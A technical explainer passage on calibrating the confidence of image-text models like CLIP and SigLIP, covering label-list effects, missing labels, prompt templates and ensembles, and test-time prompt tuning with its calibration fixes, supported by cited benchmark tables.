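In tests by Tu and colleagues, a temperature fitted on one set of labels also reduced calibration error on others. This happened because accuracy, like confidence, depends on the list. With fewer labels, the model is more confident, but it also has fewer wrong labels to choose from.

In the calibration set from the previous section, confidence and accuracy rise together when the list gets shorter. The set held 84 dogs, 12 wolves and 4 cats, all with the same logits, and T = 1.55 gave "dog" a confidence of 84%. Removing "cat" from the list, along with the four cat images, leaves 84 dogs among 96 images, or 87.5%. The softmax over "dog" and "wolf" at the same temperature gives "dog" 87.4%. In general, if the probabilities are right for a long list, they are also right for any shorter one, as long as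 every image's true label is still on the list. Shortening the list rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1, which is the correct adjustment when the images from the removed classes are gone too.

Real models only approximate this, but their accuracy falls as lists grow. In *Delving into the Openness of CLIP*, Ren, Li and colleagues (2022) used CIFAR-100, whose classes form 20 groups of five related classes. CLIP's ViT-B/32 classified 81.2% of the insect images correctly when the list held only the five insects. When they added the other 95 labels, accuracy on the same images fell to 57.0%. Accuracy fell 21 points for medium-sized mammals but only half a point for flowers, so the kind of label again mattered more than the number.

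The median lead of the correct label over its best rival was 0.005, or odds of about 1.6 to 1 at a logit scale of 100. Adding a badly chosen label can easily overturn such a lead. Ren and colleagues searched a large vocabulary for the most harmful words and found that adding "bitmap", "automobile insurance" and "equidae" to the ten CIFAR-10 labels cut accuracy by 52.7 points. Adjusting the temperature cannot correct these errors because it does not change which label ranks first.

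The argument for reusing a temperature also fails when the list omits a label but the test still includes its images. Without "dog" in the list, the model labels all 100 images, including the 84 dog photos, as wolves with 78% confidence at T = 1.55, and is correct on 12.

### Images whose true label is missing

Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models*, tested this situation on six models. They classified each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images once with all 1,000 labels and once with the image's own label removed, so every answer in the second run counted as an error. They then checked whether the correct answers from the first run had higher confidence than these errors.

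When a correct answer from CLIP's ViT-B/32 was compared with a wrong one, the correct answer had the higher softmax confidence 79.7% of the time. A confidence threshold that kept 95% of the 31,023 correct answers also accepted about 69% of the wrong ones, so only 46.2% of the accepted answers were correct, compared with 38.3% if every answer were accepted. A threshold strict enough for 95% of accepted answers to be correct kept only 3.4% of the correct answers.

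At best, the other models did somewhat better. CoCa also learns to write captions, and ImageBind and LanguageBind extend the shared embedding space to other kinds of data, such as sound. In the table, "precision" is the share of accepted answers that are correct when the threshold is set to keep 95% of the correct answers. SigLIP's figures use its sigmoid score, which ranks images in the same order as cosine similarity.

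| Model | Accuracy, full list | AUROC, softmax | AUROC, highest cosine | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 62.1% | 79.7% | 72.2% | 46.2% |
| ALIGN | 65.2% | 81.0% | 72.4% | 48.1% |
| CoCa | 63.4% | 79.0% | 73.2% | 46.0% |
| ImageBind | 76.8% | 82.8% | 79.2% | 52.8% |
| LanguageBind | 78.5% | 83.9% | 81.6% | 54.7% |
| SigLIP | 75.7% | – | 81.0% | 52.1% |

More accurate models tended to separate the two groups better. The softmax separated them better than the raw cosine did in all five models with both scores. The entropy of the softmax, which measures how evenly the probability is spread over the list, did slightly better still in four of the five.

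Precision would be higher in many applications, because half the images in this test have no correct label in the list. If only one image in ten lacked one, CLIP's precision at the same threshold would be about 89%, not counting errors on images whose correct label is in the list.

ImageNet's overlapping labels also make the task harder than it should be. When Miller and colleagues remove "laptop" from the list, a confident "notebook" for a laptop image counts as an error. Kisel and colleagues estimate that 15% to 21% of the validation images show objects from several ImageNet classes, so removing one label often leaves another that is also correct. Some of the counted errors are therefore reasonable answers that even a perfect detector could not reject.

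CLIP's confidence detects missing labels about as well as it detects ordinary mistakes, for which the AUROC was 80.7%. Miller and colleagues stress a larger difference under strict thresholds. At 95% precision, CLIP kept 30.0% of its correct answers when the errors were ordinary mistakes, but 3.4% when they came from missing labels. They suspect that missing labels produce more errors with high confidence. Part of the difference, though, comes from the number of errors, which was 50,000 for missing labels and about 19,000 for ordinary mistakes.

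Object detectors, which find and label the objects within an image, also made many errors when the correct labels were missing. Miller and colleagues ran seven detectors on 4,952 photos from COCO, removing the labels of every annotated object in each photo. Each detector produced between about 110,000 and 1.5 million wrong detections. At the threshold that kept 95% of correct detections, at most 22% of accepted detections were correct.

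### Adding more labels

Adding many more nouns to the list to avoid missing labels can make a model less accurate and worse at detecting when a label is missing. Miller and colleagues found both effects when they lengthened the ImageNet list with WordNet names that were related to existing labels, but not too closely. Each added name can cause the model to mislabel images it previously got right, and an image whose label is still missing may match one of the new names.

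They also tried adding "negatives" to the label list. If an image matches a negative better than any real label, the model answers "unknown". One set consisted of random strings of two to eight letters, such as "braxl". The other bypassed the text encoder and used random vectors drawn from a normal distribution with the same mean and spread as the real label embeddings. The table shows the effect of 2,500 negatives of each kind. "Errors left" is the share of images whose correct label is not on the list that still received a listed label.

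| Model | Accuracy, no negatives | Accuracy, random words | Errors left, random words | Accuracy, random vectors | Errors left, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 62.1% | 57.3% | 70% | 58.6% | 81% |
| ALIGN | 65.2% | 61.2% | 75% | 62.9% | 82% |
| CoCa | 63.4% | 58.2% | 69% | 63.4% | 100% |
| ImageBind | 76.8% | 68.4% | 46% | 71.9% | 67% |
| LanguageBind | 78.5% | 69.1% | 42% | 78.4% | 98% |
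| SigLIP | 75.7% | 69.0% | 52% | 21.1% | 5% |

Random words used as candidate labels removed between a quarter and three fifths of the errors but lowered accuracy by 4 to 9 points. The effect of random vectors varied much more by model. They had almost no effect on CoCa and LanguageBind, but SigLIP matched nearly every image to them, including most of the images it had classified correctly.

Adding random words to the label list can reduce the error count without improving the detector much. In CLIP and ALIGN, the images matched to these words mostly had low confidence already, so a threshold would have rejected them anyway. CLIP's precision at 95% recall rose only from 46.2% to 49.8%. In ImageBind, the words also drew matches from images that had been misclassified with high confidence, and precision rose from 52.8% to 66.1%. Some words worked far better than others, notably the string "awy"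 in ImageBind, which suggests choosing negative labels deliberately, as later methods do.

### Do independent sigmoid scores solve the problem?

In the earlier SigLIP example, adding "husky" would leave "dog" at 27% and "wolf" at 2%. Removing "dog" would also leave "wolf" at 2% instead of raising it to 88%. This makes it easier to compare scores between lists.

The highest score still depends on the list, however. Suppose each unrelated label has a one-in-a-thousand chance of scoring above the threshold on a given image, independently of the others. About 1% of images would then get at least one false match with 10 such labels, and 63% would with 1,000. Scores for real labels are not independent, so the increase would be slower, but a longer list always creates more chances for an accidental match.

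In the tests by Miller and colleagues, SigLIP's AUROC of 81.0% was higher than CLIP's, but no higher than expected for a model of its accuracy. ImageBind, with similar accuracy, reached 82.8% with an ordinary softmax. SigLIP was also worse at flagging its own ordinary mistakes, with an AUROC of 70.2% against 80.7% to 84.2% for the other models. As with MCM, a close rival label has little or no effect on SigLIP's score. The models differ in size, training data and loss, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the sigmoid.

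A cosine threshold gives the same kind of yes-or-no decision for any contrastive model. In *What Remains OOD?*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026) used one to test 37 models, including SigLIP and SigLIP 2, on images paired with 560 short phrases. For each model, they found the highest cosine between each of 2,000 background images and any phrase in use, then set the threshold so that only about 5% of the images had a highest cosine above it. The threshold therefore depends on the phrases, and adding phrases would raise it.

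The models recognized between 0.5% and 59.6% of a harder subset of the pairs. SigLIP 2 averaged 52.4% and the original SigLIP 44.9%. For this subset, Luo and colleagues chose pairs whose image had a low CLIP similarity to its phrase. Since many images came from web searches, some in the subset may not show what the phrase describes.

### Building and pruning a list

If the user does not know all the classes in advance, a language model can suggest some. *Open Ad-hoc Categorization with Contextualized Feature Learning* (2025) gives ChatGPT the known class names and asks which others the dataset is likely to contain. *QueryAdapter* (2025), a method for finding objects that match a user's request, instead generates captions for the objects in its training images and uses the most common class names in those captions as negatives.

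Generated lists of candidate labels tend to be too long. *Efficient Vocabulary-Free Fine-Grained Visual Recognition in the Age of Multimodal LLMs* (2025) keeps only the labels that its tuned CLIP model predicts for at least one training image. A wrong label therefore stays on the list if the model predicts it for even one training image.

Other methods prune the list separately for each image. *Training-Free Class Purification for Open-Vocabulary Semantic Segmentation* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) does this for segmentation, in which the model labels every pixel. The paper's method includes a step that spreads each label's score across similar parts of the image. After this step, the overlap between predicted and true regions on ADE20K, a dataset with 150 classes, averaged 7.6% with the full list and 37.5% with only the labels present in the image. A user does not know which labels are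 present, so the method estimates this. It drops labels whose region changes a lot during the spreading step. It then finds labels that cover the same region, such as "river" and "water", and compares them again on a crop of that region, using more detailed descriptions.

An incomplete list does more lasting damage if someone uses it to train the model. *Vocabulary-Incomplete Unsupervised Vision-Language Model Adaptation* (Qin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) considers methods that let CLIP label a collection of images and then tune it on its own most confident answers. If some classes are missing from the list, CLIP gives their images the names of listed classes, and the tuning reinforces the mistake. Qin and colleagues group the unlabeled images into twice as many clusters as there are names, and train with the larger clusters as extra, nameless labels. They then tested the model on a texture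 dataset with the missing names back on the list. Its accuracy on images of the omitted classes was 10 percentage points higher than with the best earlier method.

Yan (2026), in *Text Alone Predicts Which Classes a Segmentation Readout Keeps*, found a similar effect in a segmentation layer trained on 171 class names on top of a frozen image-text model. When Yan applied the layer to the 150 classes of ADE20K, the predicted regions for 51 classes had almost no overlap with the true regions, up from 12 before training, yet the layer still labeled pixels with high confidence. Classes were most at risk when their names had low cosine similarity to every name in the training list, so a user can estimate the risk from the two lists before running the model on images. Reducing the trained layer's influence on the final scores recovered many of these classes without retraining.

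## Prompt wording and prompt ensembles

CLIP's confidence for the same image and labels can change when the labels are put into different sentences. The wording can even change which label scores highest. The usual remedy is to average over many sentences.

### How a template moves the scores

The text encoder embeds the whole sentence, so "a photo of a dog" and "a sketch of a dog" have different embeddings and different cosine similarities with the same image. A template can also narrow the meaning of a word. For example, "boxer" can mean a dog or an athlete, but "a photo of a boxer, a type of pet" specifies the dog.

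At a logit scale of 100, changing one label's cosine by 0.01 changes its logit by 1, which multiplies or divides its odds against any other label by about 2.7. The table shows how a new template might change the scores for the earlier dog photo.

| Effect of the new template | Cosines: dog, wolf, cat | "dog" | "wolf" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.300, 0.270, 0.250 | 94.7% | 4.7% |
| All three fall by 0.01 | 0.290, 0.260, 0.240 | 94.7% | 4.7% |
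| Only "wolf" rises by 0.01 | 0.300, 0.280, 0.250 | 87.6% | 11.8% |
| The leads of "dog" halve | 0.300, 0.285, 0.275 | 76.6% | 17.1% |
| "dog" falls and "wolf" rises by 0.02 | 0.280, 0.290, 0.250 | 26.5% | 72.1% |

When a prompt template shifts every label's logit by the same amount, the shift cancels in the softmax and the probabilities stay the same. A template that draws the label embeddings closer together can change the probabilities. If it halves the top label's logit lead over each of the others, the effect is the same as temperature scaling with T = 2.

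Allingham, Ren and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple Zero-shot Prompt Weighting Technique to Improve Prompt Ensembling*, measured how prompts affect accuracy. CLIP's ViT-B/16 classified 63.9% of ImageNet images correctly with bare class names, 66.4% with "A photo of {label}." and 68.3% with an ensemble of 80 templates. For LiT, a Google model that also compares images with text, the figures were 78.3%, 78.2% and 78.6%, so the benefit varies between models.

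### The standard ensemble

OpenAI's researchers wrote the 80 templates for ImageNet. They include "a blurry photo of a {label}", "a sculpture of a {label}", "a photo of the large {label}" and "itap of a {label}", where "itap" is web shorthand for "I took a picture". The ensemble turns them into one embedding per label:

1. Put the label into each of the M templates.
2. Embed the M sentences and scale each embedding to length 1.
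3. Average the M embeddings.
4. Rescale the average to length 1.

With $\mathbf{t}_{k,m}$ for the embedding of label k in template m, the result is

$$\bar{\mathbf{t}}_k = \frac{\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mathbf{t}_{k,m}}{\left\lVert\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mathbf{t}_{k,m}\right\rVert}$$

For ImageNet, this means encoding 80,000 sentences once. Classifying an image then takes 1,000 comparisons, the same number as with a single template.

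The last step, rescaling the average to length 1, also affects confidence. An average of unit vectors that point in different directions is shorter than 1, so rescaling it raises the label's cosine with the image above the average for its sentences. If a label's average vector has length 0.90, a mean cosine of 0.27 becomes 0.30. If another label's sentences vary more and their average has length 0.88, the same 0.27 becomes 0.307. The second label's logit is then about 0.7 higher, although the image fits both labels' sentences equally well on average.

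### Averaging probabilities instead

An ensemble can also run the softmax separately for each template and average the probabilities. This usually gives lower confidence than averaging the logits. Suppose the only labels are "dog" and "wolf", and "dog" leads by 5 logits with one template and by 1 with another. The probabilities for "dog" are 99.3% and 73.1%, which average to 86.2%. Averaging the logits instead gives a lead of 3 and a probability of 95.3%. Averaging the embeddings is equivalent to averaging the logits, apart from the rescaling.

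The gap widens when the templates disagree. If the second template puts "wolf" ahead by 1 logit, its probability for "dog" is 26.9%. Averaging the probabilities then gives 63.1%, while averaging the logits gives "dog" a lead of 2 logits, or 88.1%. Because the softmax flattens out near 100%, a very large lead in one template adds little to the average probability, but the average logit includes all of it.

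Lower confidence improves calibration only if the model was overconfident. Averaging probabilities also requires a separate set of label embeddings for each template.

### Calibration error by template

In *C-TPT*, Yoon, Yoon and colleagues (2024) measured calibration with several templates on eleven datasets. The table gives the ECE in percent for OpenAI's ViT-B/16 without temperature scaling. The last column averages the logits from four similar templates: "a photo of a", "a photo of the", "a picture of a" and "a picture of the".

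| Dataset | "a photo of a" | "an example of" | "a photo of the cool" | Four templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 2.1 | 3.7 | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| Caltech101 (objects) | 5.5 | 7.5 | 4.4 | 6.2 |
| Pets | 4.4 | 2.9 | 4.3 | 4.9 |
| Cars | 4.3 | 2.5 | 4.6 | 7.1 |
| Flowers | 3.0 | 4.7 | 4.6 | 6.0 |
| Food | 2.4 | 2.8 | 1.1 | 3.8 |
| Aircraft | 5.1 | 7.1 | 6.1 | 4.6 |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 2.5 | 3.3 | 2.8 | 4.0 |
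| Textures | 8.5 | 4.9 | 7.4 | 13.8 |
| EuroSAT (satellite) | 7.4 | 13.4 | 14.1 | 6.0 |
| Human actions | 3.6 | 2.8 | 2.7 | 4.1 |
| Average ECE | 4.4 | 5.1 | 4.9 | 5.8 |
| Average accuracy | 63.7 | 62.0 | 61.6 | 64.2 |

The single templates have similar average errors, but changing the wording can nearly double the error on an individual dataset, as it does for satellite images. Each single template has the lowest error on three datasets. The ranking of the templates also depends on the model. With OpenAI's ResNet-50, "an example of" averaged about 4.6% and "a photo of a" averaged 5.6%. Liang and colleagues found a somewhat wider range across six templates, from 4.5% to 6.5%.

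The four-template ensemble was the most accurate and the worst calibrated. Its ECE was higher than that of "a photo of a" on nine of the eleven datasets. The other three templates, rather than the averaging, may have caused the higher ECE. With the ResNet-50, the ensemble's average ECE was no higher than the single template's, but better accuracy from an ensemble is still not evidence of better calibration.

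Yoon and colleagues found that, among templates with similar accuracy, those that spread the label embeddings further apart tended to be better calibrated. They measured spread as the average distance of the label embeddings from their center. Among templates within 3% of the best accuracy on a dataset, the correlation between spread and ECE averaged −0.70 for the ResNet-50 and −0.76 for the ViT-B/16. On Caltech101, "there are {label} objects" bunched the embeddings together and was poorly calibrated, while "this is a photo of {label}" spread them out and was well calibrated.

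Measuring the spread requires no images, and templates ranked almost the same on ImageNet's labels as on those of other datasets, with an average rank correlation of 0.92. A user could therefore discard bad templates before collecting images. But if the angles stay the same, a wider spread means larger leads and higher confidence, so choosing templates by spread is riskier for a model that is already overconfident, as Levine's models were.

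The best temperature depends less on wording. Tu and colleagues fitted T with one randomly chosen template, and the same T also reduced calibration error for other hand-written templates and for class descriptions written by a language model. This agrees with Levine and colleagues, who found that the best T changed little between prompts. A plain template such as "a photo of a {label}" is therefore good enough for fitting the temperature, though it may still be poorly calibrated without temperature scaling. These findings are consistent with the table, because temperature scaling removes the overconfidence that all templates share but leaves the differences between them.

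### Choosing and weighting templates

Adding templates helps only if they suit the images. Allingham and colleagues pooled 247 templates written for many datasets, including some for traffic signs and medical scans. When they averaged all the templates equally, the ViT-B/16 reached 63.6% accuracy on a flower dataset, no better than with bare class names. It reached 71.2% with the templates written for that dataset.

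Their method weights the templates without using any labels. It assumes that a good template produces a high best cosine on most images:

1. For each template, compute the cosine of every test image with every label.
2. From each label's cosines, subtract a baseline that shows how high they run on images in general.
3. Take the highest remaining value for each image and average these over the images. This is the template's score.
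4. Turn the scores into weights with a softmax, and use the weights when averaging the templates.

Without the second step, some of the top templates for ImageNet were like "a example of a person using {label}". Allingham and colleagues suggest two reasons. Words such as "person" are common in web captions, which may raise their cosines with any image, and many test photos show people who have nothing to do with the label. The baseline is therefore the mean of two averages, one over 20,000 images from LAION-400M and one over the test images. The first effect is small. The correlation between a word's frequency in captions and its average cosine with ImageNet photos was 0.09, and subtracting the LAION average brought it to −0.03.

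Across 16 datasets, ViT-B/16 averaged 66.1% accuracy with equal weights, 67.4% with the new weights and 67.3% with OpenAI's hand-written sets. Keeping only the templates with unusually high scores raised accuracy to 67.7%, but the researchers chose the cutoffs by their accuracy on these datasets, so that version did use labels. Adding 179 templates made with ChatGPT lowered both results slightly. The main benefit of the method is that nobody has to write templates for each task. None of these results measure ECE. The subtraction affects only the weights, so if CLIP favors a label in every template, the final scores still favor it.

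### Correcting a preference for some labels

A label can have a high cosine similarity with almost every image. The direct correction is to average each label's cosine over a collection of unlabeled images and subtract that average. Suppose the averages are 0.22 for "dog", 0.24 for "wolf" and 0.22 for "cat", and a photo has cosines of 0.27, 0.28 and 0.22. CLIP picks "wolf" with 73% confidence. After the subtraction, the scores are 0.05, 0.04 and 0.00, and CLIP picks "dog" with 73% confidence.

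Seol, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Domain Recentering and Confidence-Weighted Prior Calibration for Vision-Language Models*, estimate the preference from predicted probabilities instead. Each unlabeled image i gets a weight $w_i$, which is close to 1 if its probabilities are concentrated on one label and close to 0 if they are spread evenly. The weighted share of label c, and its corrected logit, are

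$$\pi_c = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,p_i(c)}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad z'_c = z_c - \log \pi_c$$

up to a constant that is the same for all labels. If "wolf" has twice the share of "dog", it loses 0.69 logits relative to "dog", which halves its odds. The full method first subtracts from each image embedding a weighted average of the typical embeddings of similar images, to remove what a whole group of pictures has in common.

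Seol and colleagues report an average accuracy across ten datasets of 64.6% for CLIP's ViT-B/16, 68.4% with the label correction alone and 68.7% with both steps. With both steps, accuracy rose most on the satellite images, from 50.4% to 61.7%, and fell by 1.4 points on Caltech101. The 64.6% comes from an earlier paper, while the new runs used templates written for each dataset and combined each image with its mirror image, so some of the gain may come from those changes. The study has "calibration" in its title but reports only accuracy.

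*Bridging CLIP with DINO* (2026) applies a similar correction as images arrive in batches. It keeps a running average of the predicted probabilities and lowers the logits of labels whose average exceeds 1/K.

Both versions push the predictions toward equal shares, which is right only if the classes are about equally common. If 80% of a user's photos show wolves, the correction would turn some right answers into wrong ones. *Learning What the True Labels Would Teach* (2026) points out that a disfavored name and a rare class look the same in the logits, since each shifts one label by a constant. For instance, CLIP gives too little probability to an aircraft variant named without its manufacturer, but a low share could also mean that the collection has few such aircraft. The paper's method starts from predictions forced into equal shares, re-estimates them from the images, and checks whether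 the original imbalance comes back. It uses the result to decide whether to correct the imbalance.

### Descriptions written by language models

A language model can replace templates with descriptions of what each class looks like. Baltzi, Spanos and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Templates* on 12 collections of satellite and aerial images with 17 image-text models, including CLIP and SigLIP 2. GPT-5 wrote questions suited to each collection, and five open models answered them for every class. The researchers then averaged the embeddings of the answers.

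In most combinations of model and dataset, even the descriptions from LLaMA-3.1, the most consistent of the five, gave lower accuracy than a set of simple templates such as "an overhead image of a {label}". Baltzi and colleagues attribute this to details that are true of a class but do not distinguish it from other classes. Averaging cannot remove such details if they recur across a class's descriptions.

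Subtracting the mean image embedding from every image improved the results considerably, and LLaMA's descriptions then gave the best overall accuracy. This is the label correction in another form. With $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ for the mean of the n image embeddings $\mathbf{v}_i$,

$$(\mathbf{v}-\boldsymbol{\mu})\cdot\mathbf{t}_k = \cos(\mathbf{v},\mathbf{t}_k) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\cos(\mathbf{v}_i,\mathbf{t}_k)$$

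so each label loses its average cosine over the collection. The gain therefore does not show that richer descriptions are better, since the winning combination had an advantage that the plain templates it beat did not.

Baltzi and colleagues also call this step calibration, but they report accuracy for classification. The step can make confidence scores less reliable. If the centered image embedding has length 0.7, rescaling it to length 1 increases every lead by 43%. For the dog photo, that would raise the confidence from 95% to almost 99%, even if centering itself left the leads unchanged. Anyone who needs probabilities should fit the temperature again after centering.

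### What averaging cannot remove

Averaging over templates reduces the part of the error that varies between them. Suppose a template's wording typically shifts a label's lead by 1 logit. With 80 templates whose shifts are uncorrelated, the typical error of the average is $1/\sqrt{80}$, or about 0.11 logits. But many templates are nearly identical. If their shifts have a correlation of 0.5, the error is still about 0.71 logits, and adding more templates of the same kind barely lowers it.

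A logit scale that is too high for the task affects every template in the same way, so correcting it takes a fitted temperature rather than averaging over templates. Neither method helps when the correct label is missing from the list.

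## Calibration after prompt tuning

Prompt tuning replaces the words of a hand-written template with vectors and optimizes them to improve the model's predictions. This usually raises accuracy, but it also changes the cosine similarities used to compute confidence, so a model that was well calibrated zero-shot can become badly calibrated.

### Learning a prompt from labeled images

CLIP's text encoder first turns each word of a sentence into a vector. CoOp (Context Optimization), a 2022 method, keeps the label's vectors but replaces those of "a photo of a" with trainable vectors, which all labels share. Training adjusts these vectors to lower the negative log of the correct label's softmax probability, while both encoders stay frozen. A few images per class are enough. *Open-Vocabulary Calibration for Fine-tuned CLIP* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used 16. The learned vectors need not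 match any real words, so nobody can read the resulting prompt.

Later methods build on CoOp. CoCoOp adjusts the prompt for each image, and MaPLe learns prompts for the image encoder as well as the text encoder.

### Tuning a prompt on one unlabeled image

Test-time prompt tuning (TPT), also from 2022, needs no labels and adapts the prompt to each test image separately. In the standard setup, which Liang and colleagues follow, it works like this:

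1. Start from "a photo of a" and make 63 randomly altered copies of the image, for 64 views including the original.
2. Compute the label probabilities for every view.
3. Keep the 10% of views with the lowest entropy, which are those with the most concentrated probabilities.
4. Average the probabilities of these views.
5. Change the prompt vectors by one gradient step that lowers the entropy of the average.
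6. Classify the original image with the new prompt, then reset the prompt for the next image.

With $\bar{p}_k$ for the average probability of label k, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TPT}} = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} \bar{p}_k \log \bar{p}_k$$

TPT can correct mistakes because it uses altered copies of the image. If CLIP scores "wolf" slightly higher than "dog" on the original image but scores "dog" higher on most of the selected views, the tuning step adjusts the prompt to make "dog" more probable, which may change the answer.

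### Why confidence rises faster than accuracy

The loss contains no correct label, only the model's own probabilities. Its slope with respect to the logit of label k, for a single view with entropy H, is

$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial z_k} = -p_k\,(\log p_k + H)$$

Lowering the entropy therefore raises a label's logit if its probability is above $e^{-H}$ and lowers it if the probability is below. For the earlier dog photo, with probabilities of 94.7%, 4.7% and 0.6%, the threshold is about 80%. The step raises the logit for "dog" and lowers the other two, and it would do the same with the same probabilities if the photo showed a wolf.

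Suppose a model chooses between two labels with 70% confidence on each of 100 images and gets 70 right, so it is calibrated on them. If prompt tuning widens the gap between the two labels' logits by 1 on every image, confidence rises to 86%. If tuning also corrects three predictions and makes two correct ones wrong, accuracy rises only to 71%, and the model is now overconfident by 15 percentage points.

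TPT's updates seldom correct a wrong answer. In *To Adapt or Not to Adapt?*, Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) compared predictions before and after TPT. On ImageNet and the satellite images of EuroSAT, more than 90% of the updates either left a right or wrong answer as it was or turned a right answer into a wrong one. On EuroSAT, TPT raised accuracy from 42.1% to 42.9% but also raised the ECE from 7.1% to 20.2%.

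They also tried keeping TPT's labels but replacing its confidence on each image with the zero-shot confidence. This reduced calibration error more than some published fixes did, which is good evidence that inflated confidence causes most of the miscalibration.

### Spreading the label embeddings apart

One group of repairs changes the loss during tuning. Yoon and colleagues, who had found that templates with widely spread label embeddings tend to be better calibrated, turned this into a method called C-TPT. It chooses the prompt $\mathbf{u}$ that minimizes

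$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TPT}} - \lambda\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\lVert \mathbf{t}_k - \mathbf{c} \rVert$$

where $\mathbf{t}_k$ is the embedding of label k under that prompt, $\mathbf{c}$ is the average of the K embeddings, and λ sets the weight of the spread. They used λ = 50 on most datasets. As an alternative, they fitted one temperature to TPT's outputs on labeled ImageNet images and reused it elsewhere. That helped too, but C-TPT had a lower average error without using any labels.

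Distance from the center is a crude measure of spread. If four embeddings on a circle form two identical pairs at opposite points, their average distance from their center is as large as possible, but the labels within each pair are indistinguishable. O-TPT instead pushes the embeddings toward right angles with one another. They can't all be at right angles when there are more labels than dimensions, as with ImageNet's 1,000 labels and 512-dimensional embeddings. *A-TPT* (2025) maximizes the smallest angle between any two label embeddings, which would space the four embeddings evenly around the circle, and reports better calibration than with either of the other two objectives. A fourth method, SoC, considers the labels' meanings when separating their embeddings.

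A wider spread can also raise confidence, so it is not obvious why it should correct overconfidence. Liang and colleagues call the mechanism poorly understood.

### Shrinking the logits after tuning

The other methods don't change the tuning. They rescale the tuned model's output in a way that keeps the predicted label the same. Tuning widens the range between an image's highest and lowest logits, and SaLS (sample-adaptive logit scaling) brings the logits back within the range they had before tuning.

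The range of the logits is only loosely related to confidence, which depends mainly on how far the top label's logit is above the next highest ones. For example, if tuning widens the range from 20 to 22 and raises the top label's lead over the runner-up from 1 to 3, confidence rises from 73% to 95%, counting only these two labels. Scaling the logits back to a range of 20 reduces the lead only to 2.7 and confidence to 94%.

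CoTS (confidence-based temperature scaling), which Liang and colleagues introduced in September 2026, works on the confidence directly. It fits a temperature for each image, with the zero-shot model taking the place of correct labels. After TPT has tuned the prompt, CoTS takes the six altered copies on which the tuned model has the lowest entropy and finds

$$T^* = \arg\min_{T>0}\;\frac{1}{6}\sum_{i=1}^{6}\Big(\max_k\, p_k^{\text{tuned}}(x_i;T) - \max_k\, p_k^{\text{zero-shot}}(x_i)\Big)^2$$

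It then divides the original image's logits by T*. With two labels, a tuned confidence of 90% and a zero-shot confidence of 70% would give a T of about 2.6. On a texture dataset, the fitting added 0.05 seconds per image to TPT's 0.19 seconds.

CoTS compares only the top probabilities of the zero-shot and tuned models, even if they belong to different labels. If the zero-shot model gives "wolf" 60% and the tuned model gives "dog" 80%, CoTS lowers "dog" to about 60%, although the zero-shot model gave it at most 40%.

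### How the repairs compare

Liang and colleagues ran all of these methods with OpenAI's ViT-B/16. The table gives averages, in percent, over their usual eleven datasets and over four harder variants of ImageNet. E-CoTS is CoTS with an ensemble, described below.

| Method | Accuracy, 11 datasets | ECE, 11 datasets | Accuracy, variants | ECE, variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 63.95 | 4.33 | 57.22 | 4.98 |
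| TPT | 65.19 | 11.30 | 60.74 | 11.90 |
| C-TPT | 64.57 | 5.23 | 59.25 | 6.67 |
| O-TPT | 64.05 | 4.77 | 57.51 | 4.97 |
| A-TPT | 64.12 | 4.33 | 58.20 | 4.34 |
| SoC | 63.95 | 4.31 | 58.12 | 4.87 |
| SaLS | 65.20 | 9.94 | 60.74 | 10.98 |
| CoTS | 65.19 | 4.28 | 60.74 | 5.30 |
| E-CoTS | 65.22 | 4.31 | 62.95 | 5.38 |

On the eleven datasets, CoTS, A-TPT, SoC and the untuned model have practically the same calibration, but the methods differ in accuracy. C-TPT kept half of TPT's 1.2-point accuracy gain, while O-TPT, A-TPT and SoC lost nearly all of it. These three seem to work partly by keeping the model close to its zero-shot state. On EuroSAT, for example, A-TPT had an accuracy of 42.05% and an ECE of 7.11%, compared with 42.05% and 7.10% for the untuned model.

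On some datasets, C-TPT, which spreads out the text features, is better calibrated than even the zero-shot model. On a dataset of car models, the ECE was 4.4% for the zero-shot model, 5.1% for TPT and 1.5% for C-TPT. This is likely because the zero-shot model was underconfident on this dataset, TPT was overconfident, and C-TPT fell in between.

E-CoTS also uses the altered copies for prediction. It divides all the logits by T*, then mixes the probabilities for the original image (weight α) with the average over the six selected copies (weight 1 − α). α is the average cosine between label embeddings, so the original counts for more when the labels are hard to tell apart. On the ImageNet variants, this raised accuracy from TPT's 60.74% to 62.95%, with an ECE of 5.38%. Most of the gain came from ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen to fool classifiers, where accuracy rose from 54.6% to 60.7%.

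The same ensemble works without any prompt tuning. Applied to the zero-shot model, it reached 65.21% accuracy and an ECE of 4.00% on the eleven datasets. This matches TPT's accuracy, with better calibration than any method in the table. On the ImageNet variants, it reached 61.86% accuracy and an ECE of 5.03%, so tuning added about one point of accuracy there. For many users, averaging over views may be better than tuning a prompt for every image and then correcting the model's confidence.

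### Is zero-shot confidence a sound reference?

CoTS assumes that the zero-shot model is well calibrated and that tuning barely changes accuracy. If zero-shot confidence matches zero-shot accuracy on average, giving the tuned model the same confidence leaves it underconfident by the amount its accuracy improved. On the eleven datasets, that amount is 1.2 points, which is tolerable.

The first assumption fails in both directions. The table lists the ECE, in percent, for some of the worst cases in Liang and colleagues' tests.

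| Model and dataset | Zero-shot | TPT | CoTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet-A | 21.24 | 30.96 | 17.52 |
| SigLIP, ImageNet-A | 15.90 | 17.25 | 13.91 |
| SigLIP, EuroSAT | 15.99 | 19.90 | 15.12 |
| ViT-B/16, Caltech101 | 5.91 | 4.36 | 6.13 |
| ResNet-50, Cars | 4.40 | 3.76 | 6.05 |

In the first three rows, CoTS improves on TPT but keeps most of the zero-shot model's error. In the last two, the zero-shot model was probably underconfident, because adding confidence with TPT improved calibration. CoTS removes the added confidence and does worse than TPT alone.

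The wording of the initial prompt affects CoTS less than TPT. Across seven templates on the ImageNet variants, the ECE of CoTS stayed between 5.1% and 6.0%, while TPT's ranged from 12.1% to 19.3%.

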